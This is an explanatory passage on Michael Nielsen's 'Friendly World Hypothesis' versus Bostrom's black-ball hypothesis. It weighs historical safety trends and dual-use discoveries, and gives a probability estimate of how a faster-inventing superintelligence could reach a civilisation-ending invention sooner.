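Nielsen calls a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis the *Friendly World Hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain abilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as limited as they are now. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but now doubts it.

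Over the last four centuries, Nielsen notes, science has given individuals far more power, yet people have become less violent towards one another and life has become safer. Societies have also spent heavily on protection, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Nielsen worries that societies build such defences slowly, while a superintelligence might discover new dangers quickly.

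The Friendly World Hypothesis is compatible with the fifth premise. Fission changed the world without ending civilisation, and the next discovery of that size might be mainly beneficial, like the Haber process. Many discoveries bring both benefits and dangers. Quantum mechanics, for example, underlies semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology as well as nuclear weapons.

Humanity's safe record so far is also too short to rule out a black ball. Brian Potter's list of about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 contains none that destroyed civilisation. If each had carried a 0.1% risk of doing so, the chance of all 190 being safe would have been 83% (0.999<sup>190</sup>), so the record is consistent with that risk. But at the same risk, the next 1,000 inventions would have a 63% chance of including at least one black ball, and a system that invented faster would get through those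 1,000 sooner.
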